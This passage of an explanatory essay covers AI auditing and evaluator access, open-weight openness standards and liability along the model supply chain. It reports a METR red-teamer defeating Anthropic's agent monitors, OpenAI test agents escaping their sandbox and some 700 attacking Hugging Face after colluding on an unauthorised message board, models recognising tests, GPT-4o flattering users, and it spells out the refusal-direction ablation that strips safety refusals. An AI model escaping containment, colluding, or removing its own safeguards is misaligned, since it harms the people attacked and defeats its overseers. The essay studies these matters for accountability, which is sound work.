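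Casper and colleagues replied that queries can prove a failure exists but can't rule one out, since nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible requests. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards complying, whereas an auditor limited to queries mostly has to guess. Researchers had already developed attacks this way on open models and then used them against GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret. An auditor with the weights can also train the model on a few harmful examples, which has almost completely undone the safeguards of some language models. If the chatbot then answered the 300 requests in detail, it would be clear that the 99% measured how often it withheld dangerous knowledge, not whether it had any.

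Inspecting a model's internal workings might even provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If she can only query the model, she has to look for pandering in its answers. White-box access would also let her check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish between conservative and liberal users. If they don't, the model can hardly treat the two groups differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for such checks were imperfect.

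Records matter more for accountability than for testing. Outsiders may discover that a model fails by querying it, but only internal documents can show that managers knew about the failure and released the model anyway. Training data can also reveal problems, as when researchers examined some widely used datasets and found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, the ability to query a system, is the minimum for any informative audit because it provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves. This is a fair point, since an auditor could study a chatbot's weights and learn nothing about a filter the developer has placed in front of it. But the paper goes too far in calling the results of such audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, because models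 can sometimes recognise a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training.

Black-box testing is also the only level that non-experts can attempt on their own, and it gives them limited evidence. Someone who sends a chatbot 20 harmful requests and gets 20 refusals still can't rule out a failure rate of 16%, by the same Wilson formula.

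### How much access have testers had?

In 2025 testers still worked mainly by querying the model, and they had little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that 20 business days are appropriate for most model evaluations. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to the same paper, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. They find the obvious problems but can miss others, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise found that early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch and depended on the developer's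 discretion.

More time is only a partial solution, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge in the paper on external access. It can delay a release, and a developer may change the model so much during the 20 days that the testers evaluate a different version from the one the public gets.

Governments have some access to models that other outsiders lack. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Under the new agreements, developers may provide models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*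 (2026). In the refusal example, testers could then find out what someone would gain by getting past the refusals, which the published 99% figure doesn't measure.

The deepest access by independent groups also dates from 2026. From February to March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited step-by-step reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR as having more access and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements.

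In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's staff had that knowledge but missed the flaw, so an outsider's perspective evidently helped too. This is probably the clearest case so far of an outsider correcting what a developer believed about its own safeguards.

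In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

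The outsiders deserve only part of the credit for this correction. OpenAI was already investigating when they arrived, gave them over a thousand complete transcripts and published its own report on the same day. It isn't clear what OpenAI would have published without them. The outsiders' access was also limited. Charnock and colleagues note in the paper on embedded assessments that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

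Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk teams. If the companies keep these promises, outsiders can follow changes as they happen, which a report published on release day doesn't allow.

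### Who pays, and who decides what the public sees?

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to be lenient. METR followed its usual policy and took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. METR states on its website that companies do give it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models) for its research. Much of the field relies on philanthropy, which Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withdrawing money, though the industry as a whole still could.

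Evaluators can come to depend on developers for access, just as they can for money. The four companies had no right to approve METR's Frontier Risk Report, an improvement on some earlier agreements, but they could redact any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR is unusually frank in saying that its need for good working relationships influenced such decisions.

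A company could also withdraw silently before approving the release of any non-public information. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth withdrew. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is.

For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and the investigators also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. They state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, though the investigators are named and have reputations to lose. Amodei has proposed a narrower rule, under which a company could remove secrets but not findings that merely embarrass it.

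Government institutes don't need AI companies' money, but they answer to politicians, who may have their own interest in the results of an evaluation. In November 2026, officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had instructions to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

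The government's rules for testing have been secret too. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), but it had not published the framework by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A nonprofit sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government, which then declined to hand over key ones (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Unless the public can see the rules, it can't tell how much a pass shows about a model, though there may be good security reasons to withhold particular tests.

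Laws have begun to reduce developers' discretion. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law on frontier AI lets companies design their own safety practices but gives public bodies powers to verify what they disclose. Illinois goes further and requires annual third-party audits of large developers' compliance, although the developers still hire the auditors.

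### What should testers publish, and what protects them?

Outside testing can be as opaque as a developer's own. A report that an unnamed firm "found no serious problems" adds little to the 99% figure in the model card. Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's methods and level of access.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that a report should let readers judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, let other evaluators replicate it. An international network of government institutes, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, has issued guidance on automated tests, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. These tests often use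 one language model to score another's answers, so readers need to know how reliable the scorer is. Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard "Fairness Card" that would list the types of prompt, the model's settings, the scoring method, how refusals were treated and the statistical uncertainty.

For the invented chatbot, a useful report would describe how the testers found or wrote the 300 requests, how often they tried each one, which version of the product they used and what they counted as a refusal. It might reasonably leave out the requests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, summarising the Canadian proposal, notes that evaluators may need to withhold details about weapons or ways around safeguards, to prevent misuse and to keep the questions out of future training data. Withholding the requests makes exact replication harder, but evaluators could still share them privately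 with each other.

Testers also face legal risks, because trying to make a model misbehave can look like misuse. The usual proposal is a *safe harbour*, a developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing within agreed limits. Software companies make similar promises to people who look for security flaws, a practice the US cybersecurity agency recommends. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest including such a promise and protection for whistleblowers in every evaluation agreement. They also cite a 2024 proposal for safe harbours that would protect good-faith researchers from account suspension as well as lawsuits.

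Independent researchers need that second kind of protection most. An invited evaluator has a contract and someone to call at the company, but a journalist or academic testing a chatbot through an ordinary account can lose that account halfway through the study. If only invited testers are protected, developers in effect choose who may check their claims.

### Why do developers limit access?

In their safety policies, developers mostly qualify their promises of outside evaluation. OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will do so "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) similarly treats outside assessments as a complement to the companies' own.

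Some of the reasons for caution about outside access are sound. A thief who obtained the weights could copy the model and remove its safeguards. An evaluator with only grey-box access can still work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from word probabilities. A version without refusals would help a malicious tester carry out a cyberattack, and a leaked list of successful attacks would help other people do so. Evaluators who visit several companies may unintentionally pass trade secrets between them.

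Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can do much of their work without having the weights. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let the auditor run white-box tests remotely, though designing an interface that is both flexible and secure was still an unsolved problem in 2024. The auditor can also prepare tests on a mock version of the model, which the developer then runs on the real one. Another option is for auditors to work on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices inside the banks they examine, with read-only access to the relevant systems. Confidentiality agreements, company laptops and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor further reduce the risk of leaks. Developers already accept a similar risk from their own researchers,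 who may be free to leave for a rival.

The fear of embarrassment and lawsuits is harder to remove. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI developer might worry that a frank audit would also end up in court. As long as audits are voluntary, companies that invite them take on a risk that others can avoid. Charnock and colleagues say developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything damaging would provide no assurance. This seems right, and it is also an argument for compulsory audits, because the more open companies would then no longer be at a disadvantage.

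The drawback of confidential access is that the public sees only a summary of the evidence, so people have to judge whether to trust the auditor. It is still an improvement if the auditor is competent, independent of the developer and free to publish negative findings. If the auditor discloses who paid for the report and who could edit it, a non-expert can check the last two conditions much more easily than whether a chatbot refuses 99% of harmful requests.

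## How much can outsiders learn from a model whose weights are public?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware gets much of the white-box access that auditors of closed models have had to negotiate. They don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, finish their work within a week or let the developer redact their report. But to learn how the developer made the model, they also need the training code and data, which few developers release.

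### What can a researcher do with weights, code and data?

A researcher who downloads the loan model's weights can run white-box tests as often as she likes, without the software company knowing what she is looking for. She can also keep the file, so another researcher can repeat a test years later on exactly the same version. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose work broke after unannounced updates.

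But she can't work backwards from the weights to the training data. A very small model shows why. Suppose a lender estimates the monthly repayment a customer can afford with this formula:

repayment = 0.2 × income + 50

The weights are 0.2 and 50. The lender might have learned them from three customers with incomes of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 and repayments of 250, 450 and 650. Two customers with incomes of 500 and 4,000 and repayments of 150 and 850 would have produced the same formula. Nobody can tell from the two weights which customers the lender used, how many there were or whether they had agreed to the use of their data.

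A large model has billions of weights, but the problem is similar. Bradley Kühn (2024) compares training to "highly lossy compression" in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*. Large models memorise some passages, and researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce one. This is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but if the model fails to reproduce a passage, that doesn't show it was absent.

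The training code shows which settings the developer used and how it processed the data, for example whether the software company discarded every application with a missing payslip. Another lender could use the code to train a similar model on its own records. Without the original data, though, it couldn't rebuild the original model or find out how many self-employed people were in that data.

With the training data as well, a researcher could count the self-employed applicants, or remove a suspicious batch of records and retrain the model to see what changes. She could also check whether the data included questions from a published test, which matters for the 99% refusal rate discussed above. Even if she retrained on the same data, she might not get an identical model, because developers themselves find it difficult to repeat a large training run exactly.

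### Two standards for openness

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of all the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This description, which the Open Source Initiative calls "data information", must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can obtain any part that is public or for sale.

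*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a model release and sorts them into three cumulative classes. Class III, "Open Model", is the lowest. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the training code and the code and data for testing the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data and a detailed research paper.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do with it | Open Source AI Definition | Model Openness Framework |
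|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights and architecture | Run, test, inspect and retrain the finished model | Required | Class III and above |
| Description of the training data | Look for gaps and likely biases | Required in detail | Class III and above, as a summary |
| Training code | See how the developer trained the model and reuse the method | Required | Class II and above |
| Training data | Search the data, trace errors to them and train a similar model | Required only where the developer can legally share them | Class I |
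| Intermediate versions of the weights | See when in training a behaviour appeared | Optional | Class I |

Each standard is stricter than the other in some cases. If the software company published everything except its past customers' financial records, which privacy law protects, it could meet the Open Source Initiative's definition by describing the records thoroughly. However, it could reach only Class II of the framework. A developer that released its weights and some documentation but no training code could reach Class III but would fail the definition. DeepSeek's R1 model was in Class III in January 2025, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

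White and colleagues grade models by how complete their release is, but a model whose licence restricts its use doesn't qualify for any class. This excludes BLOOM, which more than a thousand volunteers and researchers built, because its licence forbids certain harmful uses. For someone who wants to examine a model, such a restriction seems a minor defect compared with missing data, so a model's class is an imperfect guide to how much outsiders can learn from it.

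### Must developers release the training data?

The two standards differ most over training data, as do people in the open-source movement. In the answers to common questions that accompany *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative gives three reasons for accepting a description of the data.

It argues that training data do not play the same role for a model as source code does for a program. Open-source licences entitle users to a program in the form a programmer would choose for changing it. People who modify a model usually start from the weights and train them a little further. The volunteers who helped draft the definition considered the training and data-processing code more important for this than the data.

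The law also limits what training data developers can release. A hospital can't publish patient records, and developers often can't redistribute copyrighted text even when they can legally train on it. Some Indigenous communities restrict the sharing of their knowledge. The definition of "public domain" also varies by country, so a developer may be confident that it can use a text but unsure whether it can share it.

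The organisation also expects that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while closed developers kept training on everything else.

Critics reject the first of these arguments. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data are a neural network's source code, because they determine what it does. Debian is a volunteer-run operating system with strict rules about what counts as free software. A contributor to a Debian mailing list (2025) accepts that weights are enough for some modifications, but points out that nobody can analyse them to learn how the developer built the model or labelled its data. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) contains a proposal to keep models without their original training data out of the main collection. Eight members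 seconded it, but the proposer withdrew it.

Kühn mainly objects that the public can't reproduce a system from a description of its data. He also says the Open Source Initiative chose a weaker rule because it didn't want a definition that no existing system could meet. But a stricter rule might still have admitted some systems. The volunteers found that five models or model families passed, including OLMo, from the nonprofit Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Both groups had published their training data, though they may not have had the right to redistribute every text. Kühn isn't sure that releasing all the data is the only acceptable rule, and would have preferred the organisation to publish recommendations until people understood the technology better.

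The two sides are partly answering different questions. The Open Source Initiative has a good case that developers can modify a model without its original data. The critics have the better argument about examining a model, and the organisation concedes as much when it says that open data provide "the best way to enable users to study the system". As with other documentation, outsiders can't check a description of the data without seeing the data. Where the law prevents publication, giving an auditor confidential access might be a reasonable substitute, though neither standard requires it.

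It is unclear how much authority the definition has gained. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that it "did not gain support" and that people now speak of "open weight" models instead. OpenUK, a British industry body, is not a neutral source. FOSS Force (2025) reported that its chief executive, Amanda Brock, was a prominent critic of the definition, and OpenUK was Meta's partner in launching Llama 2, a model that does not meet the definition. By contrast, *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the EU make the definition a minimum condition for public funding and use the Model Openness Framework to reward developers who go further.

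### How open are current models?

The most prominent releases fall short of both the definition and Class I. Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None came with the "data recipe" that the definition asks for. This is a stronger criticism than that none released its data, because a developer can meet the requirement by describing the data without releasing it.

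Mozilla's summary doesn't make its test entirely clear. It lists ten criteria beside the result, but they come from the older definition of open-source software, which has no requirement for training data. The sixteen releases show what well-known developers choose to release, but they can't represent every open model or show what is possible. Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with its weights, data and training code, so that model was presumably not among the sixteen.

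Developers that publish weights don't reliably publish better documentation. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that two developers of open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points, while three others, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. The researchers count those three among the most influential open developers. The eight companies whose flagship models were closed averaged about 35, so an outsider could typically read slightly more about a closed model than about one from those three developers.

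Selling to businesses may explain IBM's and AI21 Labs' high scores better than their open weights do, since Writer, which has similar customers, scored 72 with a closed model. Still, someone who downloads a DeepSeek or Alibaba model can investigate many things the developer hasn't written about, which they can't do with a closed model that has the same score. The index measures disclosure and gives little credit for this.

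Models in the same family can differ in how open they are. According to the software analyst firm RedMonk (2026), Alibaba released a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion weights under a standard open-source licence, but released the version with 2.4 trillion under a licence that restricts commercial use. The claim that "Qwen is open" could therefore be misleading about the model behind a commercial product, even if it is true of the one on a researcher's computer.

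### What does a fully open model make possible?

A few projects release nearly everything. Ai2 publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Another example is Apertus, the Swiss model that Mozilla praises, which comes from two universities and the national supercomputing centre. Researchers can use these releases to connect a model's behaviour to its training data.

Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues made a discovery of this kind in 2022 with models from EleutherAI, which had also published the models' training text. They gave the models arithmetic problems and counted how often the numbers in each problem appeared in that text. The models did much better with common numbers. In some tests, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common 10% of numbers than for the least common 10%. A model that had learned a general method of multiplication shouldn't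 show such a difference.

Anyone with the weights could have found that the models got some sums right and others wrong. But the researchers had to search the training data to see that the errors varied with how often the numbers appeared in it. This is a correlation, and the models were weak by today's standards, so we can't infer much about current models from the size of the gap. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a good average test score means a model has mastered the skill.

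Open data can also help people who would never search a dataset themselves. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool highlights phrases in an OLMo answer that also occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. A user who sees that a medical claim matches a sentence on a sales page has reason to doubt it. The tool needs some explanation, because a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and a reader could easily mistake it for a citation.

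Full openness doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Smith and colleagues cite Boltz-1, a scientific model that MIT researchers released with its training data and that matched the best in its field. They also note that fully open models usually get less attention and use than large companies' models. Outsiders can therefore learn the most about models that relatively few people use.

### Do many eyes find flaws?

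Supporters of open-source software often quote the programmer Eric Raymond's maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The same argument for open AI models is that thousands of strangers will find problems that a developer's own staff would miss or hide. Researchers have made important discoveries using open weights.

Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied in three steps how 13 open-weight chat models refuse harmful requests.

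1. They gave each model harmful and harmless requests and recorded its *activations*, the long lists of numbers it calculates while processing text.
2. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they scaled to length one and called *r*.
3. They ran the models again and removed this direction from every list of activations *x*, using the formula *x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*.

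For example, if the vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, with *r* = (1, 0) and *x* = (3, 2), then *x* · *r* would be 3 and the result would be (0, 2). The operation removes the part of *x* that lies along *r* and leaves the rest unchanged. After this change, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless ones. Safety training that had looked thorough from the outside depended on one removable feature, and no outsider could have demonstrated this by querying a closed model.

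Outsiders have also found improvements. Federico Bianchi and colleagues trained Meta's Llama models to follow instructions and found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training set, made them considerably safer. Too many examples made the models refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Both results came from small teams outside the company that built the model, and are good evidence for the many-eyes argument.

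The fact that outsiders can examine a model is weak evidence that someone will find its flaws. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. If attention follows downloads, the most widely used models get most of the scrutiny. That is appropriate, but a small company might build its loan software on one of the neglected models. Even popular models may not keep people's attention for long. The same paper describes users as "nomadic" because they crowd around a new release and soon leave for the next. Contributors mostly work on performance and seldom correct faults.

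Many potential investigators cannot afford to study the largest models. At two bytes per weight, the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max takes up about 54 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. The 2.4-trillion-weight version takes up about 4,800 gigabytes, or 1,200 after the same compression, and needs a cluster of expensive chips. A researcher who can afford to study only the small version has to guess whether her findings apply to the large one. Retraining a large model would cost far more, so even if its data and code were fully released, only a few institutions could repeat the training.

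Examining a model also takes different skills from examining a program. An experienced programmer can read a line of code and see that it fails to check a password, but nobody can tell what a single weight, such as 0.0173, means by reading it. Investigators therefore have to experiment, and they can easily miss a fault that appears only in response to a particular phrase. This is one reason Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) argue in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that the security benefits of open-source software don't fully carry over to AI.

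Those benefits have limits in software too. Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read private data from the memory of web servers, was in the OpenSSL encryption software from 2012 until researchers found it in 2014. A large part of the internet relied on OpenSSL, but only a handful of people maintained it. Shellshock, a flaw in a program on most Linux and Mac computers, went unnoticed for about 25 years. The code for both programs was public throughout, but many users probably assumed that someone else had checked it.

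White and colleagues offer a more encouraging case from 2024, when someone planted a back door in XZ, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Andres Freund, an engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, investigated, and exposed the attack within weeks of its release. Because the software was open, he could trace the delay to its source and others could quickly confirm what he found. But he wasn't reviewing XZ at the time, and a less curious engineer might have ignored the delay. Public access makes such discoveries possible, but someone still has to pay for regular checks.

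Outsiders also can't learn from public weights what filters and instructions an operator adds to a website or app, and White and colleagues note that developers disclose little about these. A flaw in the downloaded model is a reason to suspect that the product has the same flaw, but someone still has to test the product itself.

### Is "open" a misleading label?

*Open-washing* means calling a model open while withholding what people need to examine or rebuild it. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who study language technology, made this accusation in a 2024 paper on generative AI and the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts some open-source models from part of its documentation duties, so a company that uses the label may avoid some of those duties as well as improve its reputation. The following January, Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) called DeepSeek's models "at best" open weights, because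 the company had promoted them as open source while keeping secret its training data and crucial parts of the training process.

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue more broadly that even the most open releases give the public little power over AI, because building and running large models still takes data centres that few organisations own. A company can also benefit from openness without giving up control. If thousands of developers build on its model or programming tools, its design choices become the standard and it gets improvements for free. On this view, publishing the training data would make a model easier to study but would barely change who can build one.

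Some misleading labels are mistakes rather than deliberate deceptions. Gabriel Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, analysed about 20,000 Hugging Face models that turned up in searches for "open" or "open source" and found that nearly 60% had no licence. Users can't tell what they may legally do with these models, and developers gain nothing obvious from omitting a licence, so carelessness is a likely explanation. Paris and colleagues add that open-washing is hard to identify while people disagree about what "open" means. The accusation of open-washing is strongest against large companies with legal departments, which can be expected to know what their licences say.

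Lee and colleagues partly defend incomplete releases. They analysed 134 of the most discussed threads on relevant topics from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. Some members, whom the researchers call purists, insisted that an open-source model must come with everything needed to rebuild it, or argued over how software licences apply. Others, the pragmatists, cared about what they could do with a release. One pragmatist called the source of a language model "economically useless", since hardly anyone can afford to retrain it, and valued the weights much more.

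The members had practical reasons for this view, and none of their work required the original training data. One used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' information on a local machine. Another calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. When a member released a promising small model but couldn't afford to train larger ones, others donated computing power and produced versions several times larger.

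Lee and colleagues conclude that critics who look only at formal definitions overlook this value. They also found that forum members were well aware of what was missing from "open" releases, so the label hadn't misled them. But these were enthusiasts who chose to discuss AI models, and a purchasing officer or a legislator may know much less. The study shows that partly open models are useful to people who understand their limits, but not that the label is harmless to everyone else.

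An open-weight model can also be useful without being transparent. The therapist can be sure that no patient information leaves the machine, which is a good reason to prefer such a model. But the therapist knows no more than anyone else about whose writing the model learned from, or whether its training data included bad medical advice. Non-experts can struggle to get even the practical benefits, and one forum member described installing a local model as a "usability nightmare". A developer that labels its model "open weights; training data not released" keeps these benefits and tells buyers much more than one that just calls its model "open".

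## Who is answerable for an open-weight model after its release?

People who download a model can study it, change it, pass it on and build products with it. By the time it gives someone a harmful answer, several companies may have worked on it without dealing with each other. The original developer can no longer control the model, and the people who now control it may know little about how it was made.

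### From the developer to the user

Suppose a large AI company trains a general-purpose language model and publishes the weights. A small firm *fine-tunes* the model (trains it a little further) on questions and answers about medicines, and uploads the new version to Hugging Face. An app company downloads that version and builds a chatbot for patients. A user asks whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood thinner. The chatbot says yes, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

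| | What they know | What they can change | What they could reasonably have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | How it trained and tested the original model | Nothing in other people's copies | Faults in the original, and the decision to release it |
| **Fine-tuner** | What it added, but little about the original training | The weights of its own version | Faults that its training introduced |
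| **Hosting platform** | Who uploaded the file, and how often people download it | Whether the file stays on the site | Keeping a model online after learning that it is dangerous |
| **App company** | Its own instructions and filters, and the conversations it logs | Its copy of the model and everything around it | How the finished product behaves |
| **User** | Her health, and what she will do with the answer | Only her question | How she uses the answer |

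None of the parties in the table sees the whole chain. Companies can see little beyond the firms they have contracts with, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls an "accountability horizon", a term from Cobbe and colleagues (2023). A customer of a closed service has a contract with its provider, but this app company may never have had any contact with the fine-tuner or the developer. Users understand best how they will use a system, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, but they may not know about faults that people further up the chain have already found.

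*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that each participant should be liable for the layer it controls. A company wouldn't become responsible for layers it can't control just because a record names it as the system's owner. This seems fair, but the patient would have to find out which layer failed, and she can't inspect any of them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should help people in her position. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), it treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. Its liability is strict, so she wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but she would still have to show that the product was defective and injured her.

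Developers often object to liability for what other people do with their models. The newsletter article *How the U.S. One Big Beautiful Bill Will Shape AI Regulation* compares a vetoed California safety bill to holding a hammer's maker liable when someone uses it to do harm. The comparison works for deliberate misuse, but a manufacturer is liable for a hammer whose head flies off in normal use, and the patient was using the chatbot normally. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported in autumn 2026 that several US senators from both parties want to go further and make both the makers and the users of advanced models liable for misuse.

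### What can the developer no longer do?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could release a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone install it. Hugging Face could remove the file, which would make it harder to find, but existing copies would keep working.

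The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to recall a model from the market. Recalling an open-weight model could stop its official distribution but wouldn't remove the copies already on other people's computers.

The developer can't monitor those copies either. A company that runs a closed model can check who its customers are, look for misuse and suspend accounts. It can also put filters around the model, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch such filters off. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards inside the model, and Casper and colleagues note that this can happen even when the fine-tuner means no harm. The medicines firm might have trained away the original model's warnings about drug interactions without noticing.

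The developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. It can let a small group try the model first, or remove dangerous material from the training data, since it is hard to make a model forget it later. Casper and colleagues cite one filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Filtering has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It is hard to tell why the results differ, partly because developers often omit from their model cards how much data they removed.

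A developer can still be accountable in Bovens's sense after it has lost control of a model. A court or regulator can ask what the developer tested, what it knew and why it released the model. Being unable to recall published weights is a poor excuse for having skipped the tests, because any developer can foresee that problem before release.

### What can a deployer do with its own copy?

The app company is a *deployer*, a company that puts a model to use. Since it has its own copy, it can keep using the version it tested and try real patients' questions on it in private. It can also log each answer with the exact version and settings, and run the same question again years later. A customer of a closed service can save questions and answers, but can't rerun the questions once the provider has retired the model.

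These abilities help with accountability. After the patient's injury, an investigator could put her question to the original model, the fine-tuned version and the complete app. If the original model's answer included a warning about bleeding and the fine-tuned version's didn't, the fault probably came from fine-tuning. With a closed model, only the provider could make this comparison, and only if it had kept the old versions.

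But the app company has to deal with a frozen model's faults itself, because no provider will repair them overnight. If it keeps no logs, it also gives up most of the advantage of a frozen model. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, writes that lower costs, privacy and control are attracting organisations to open-weight models, but that many are not addressing the risks. Many app companies also rent an open-weight model from a cloud company instead of running it themselves, which involves another company and reduces their control.

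### Can documents carry responsibility down the chain?

A developer can set conditions on how a model is used, even though it can't enforce them technically. Chae and colleagues, whose survey of 500 popular models appears above, argue that model cards are insufficient for setting these conditions. A developer can use a card to warn that a model is unreliable about drug interactions, but the warning doesn't forbid anyone to build a medical app, and it doesn't determine who pays when the app injures someone. Chae and colleagues therefore want developers to combine cards with an *acceptable use policy*, which lists forbidden uses, and a licence that makes the policy legally binding.

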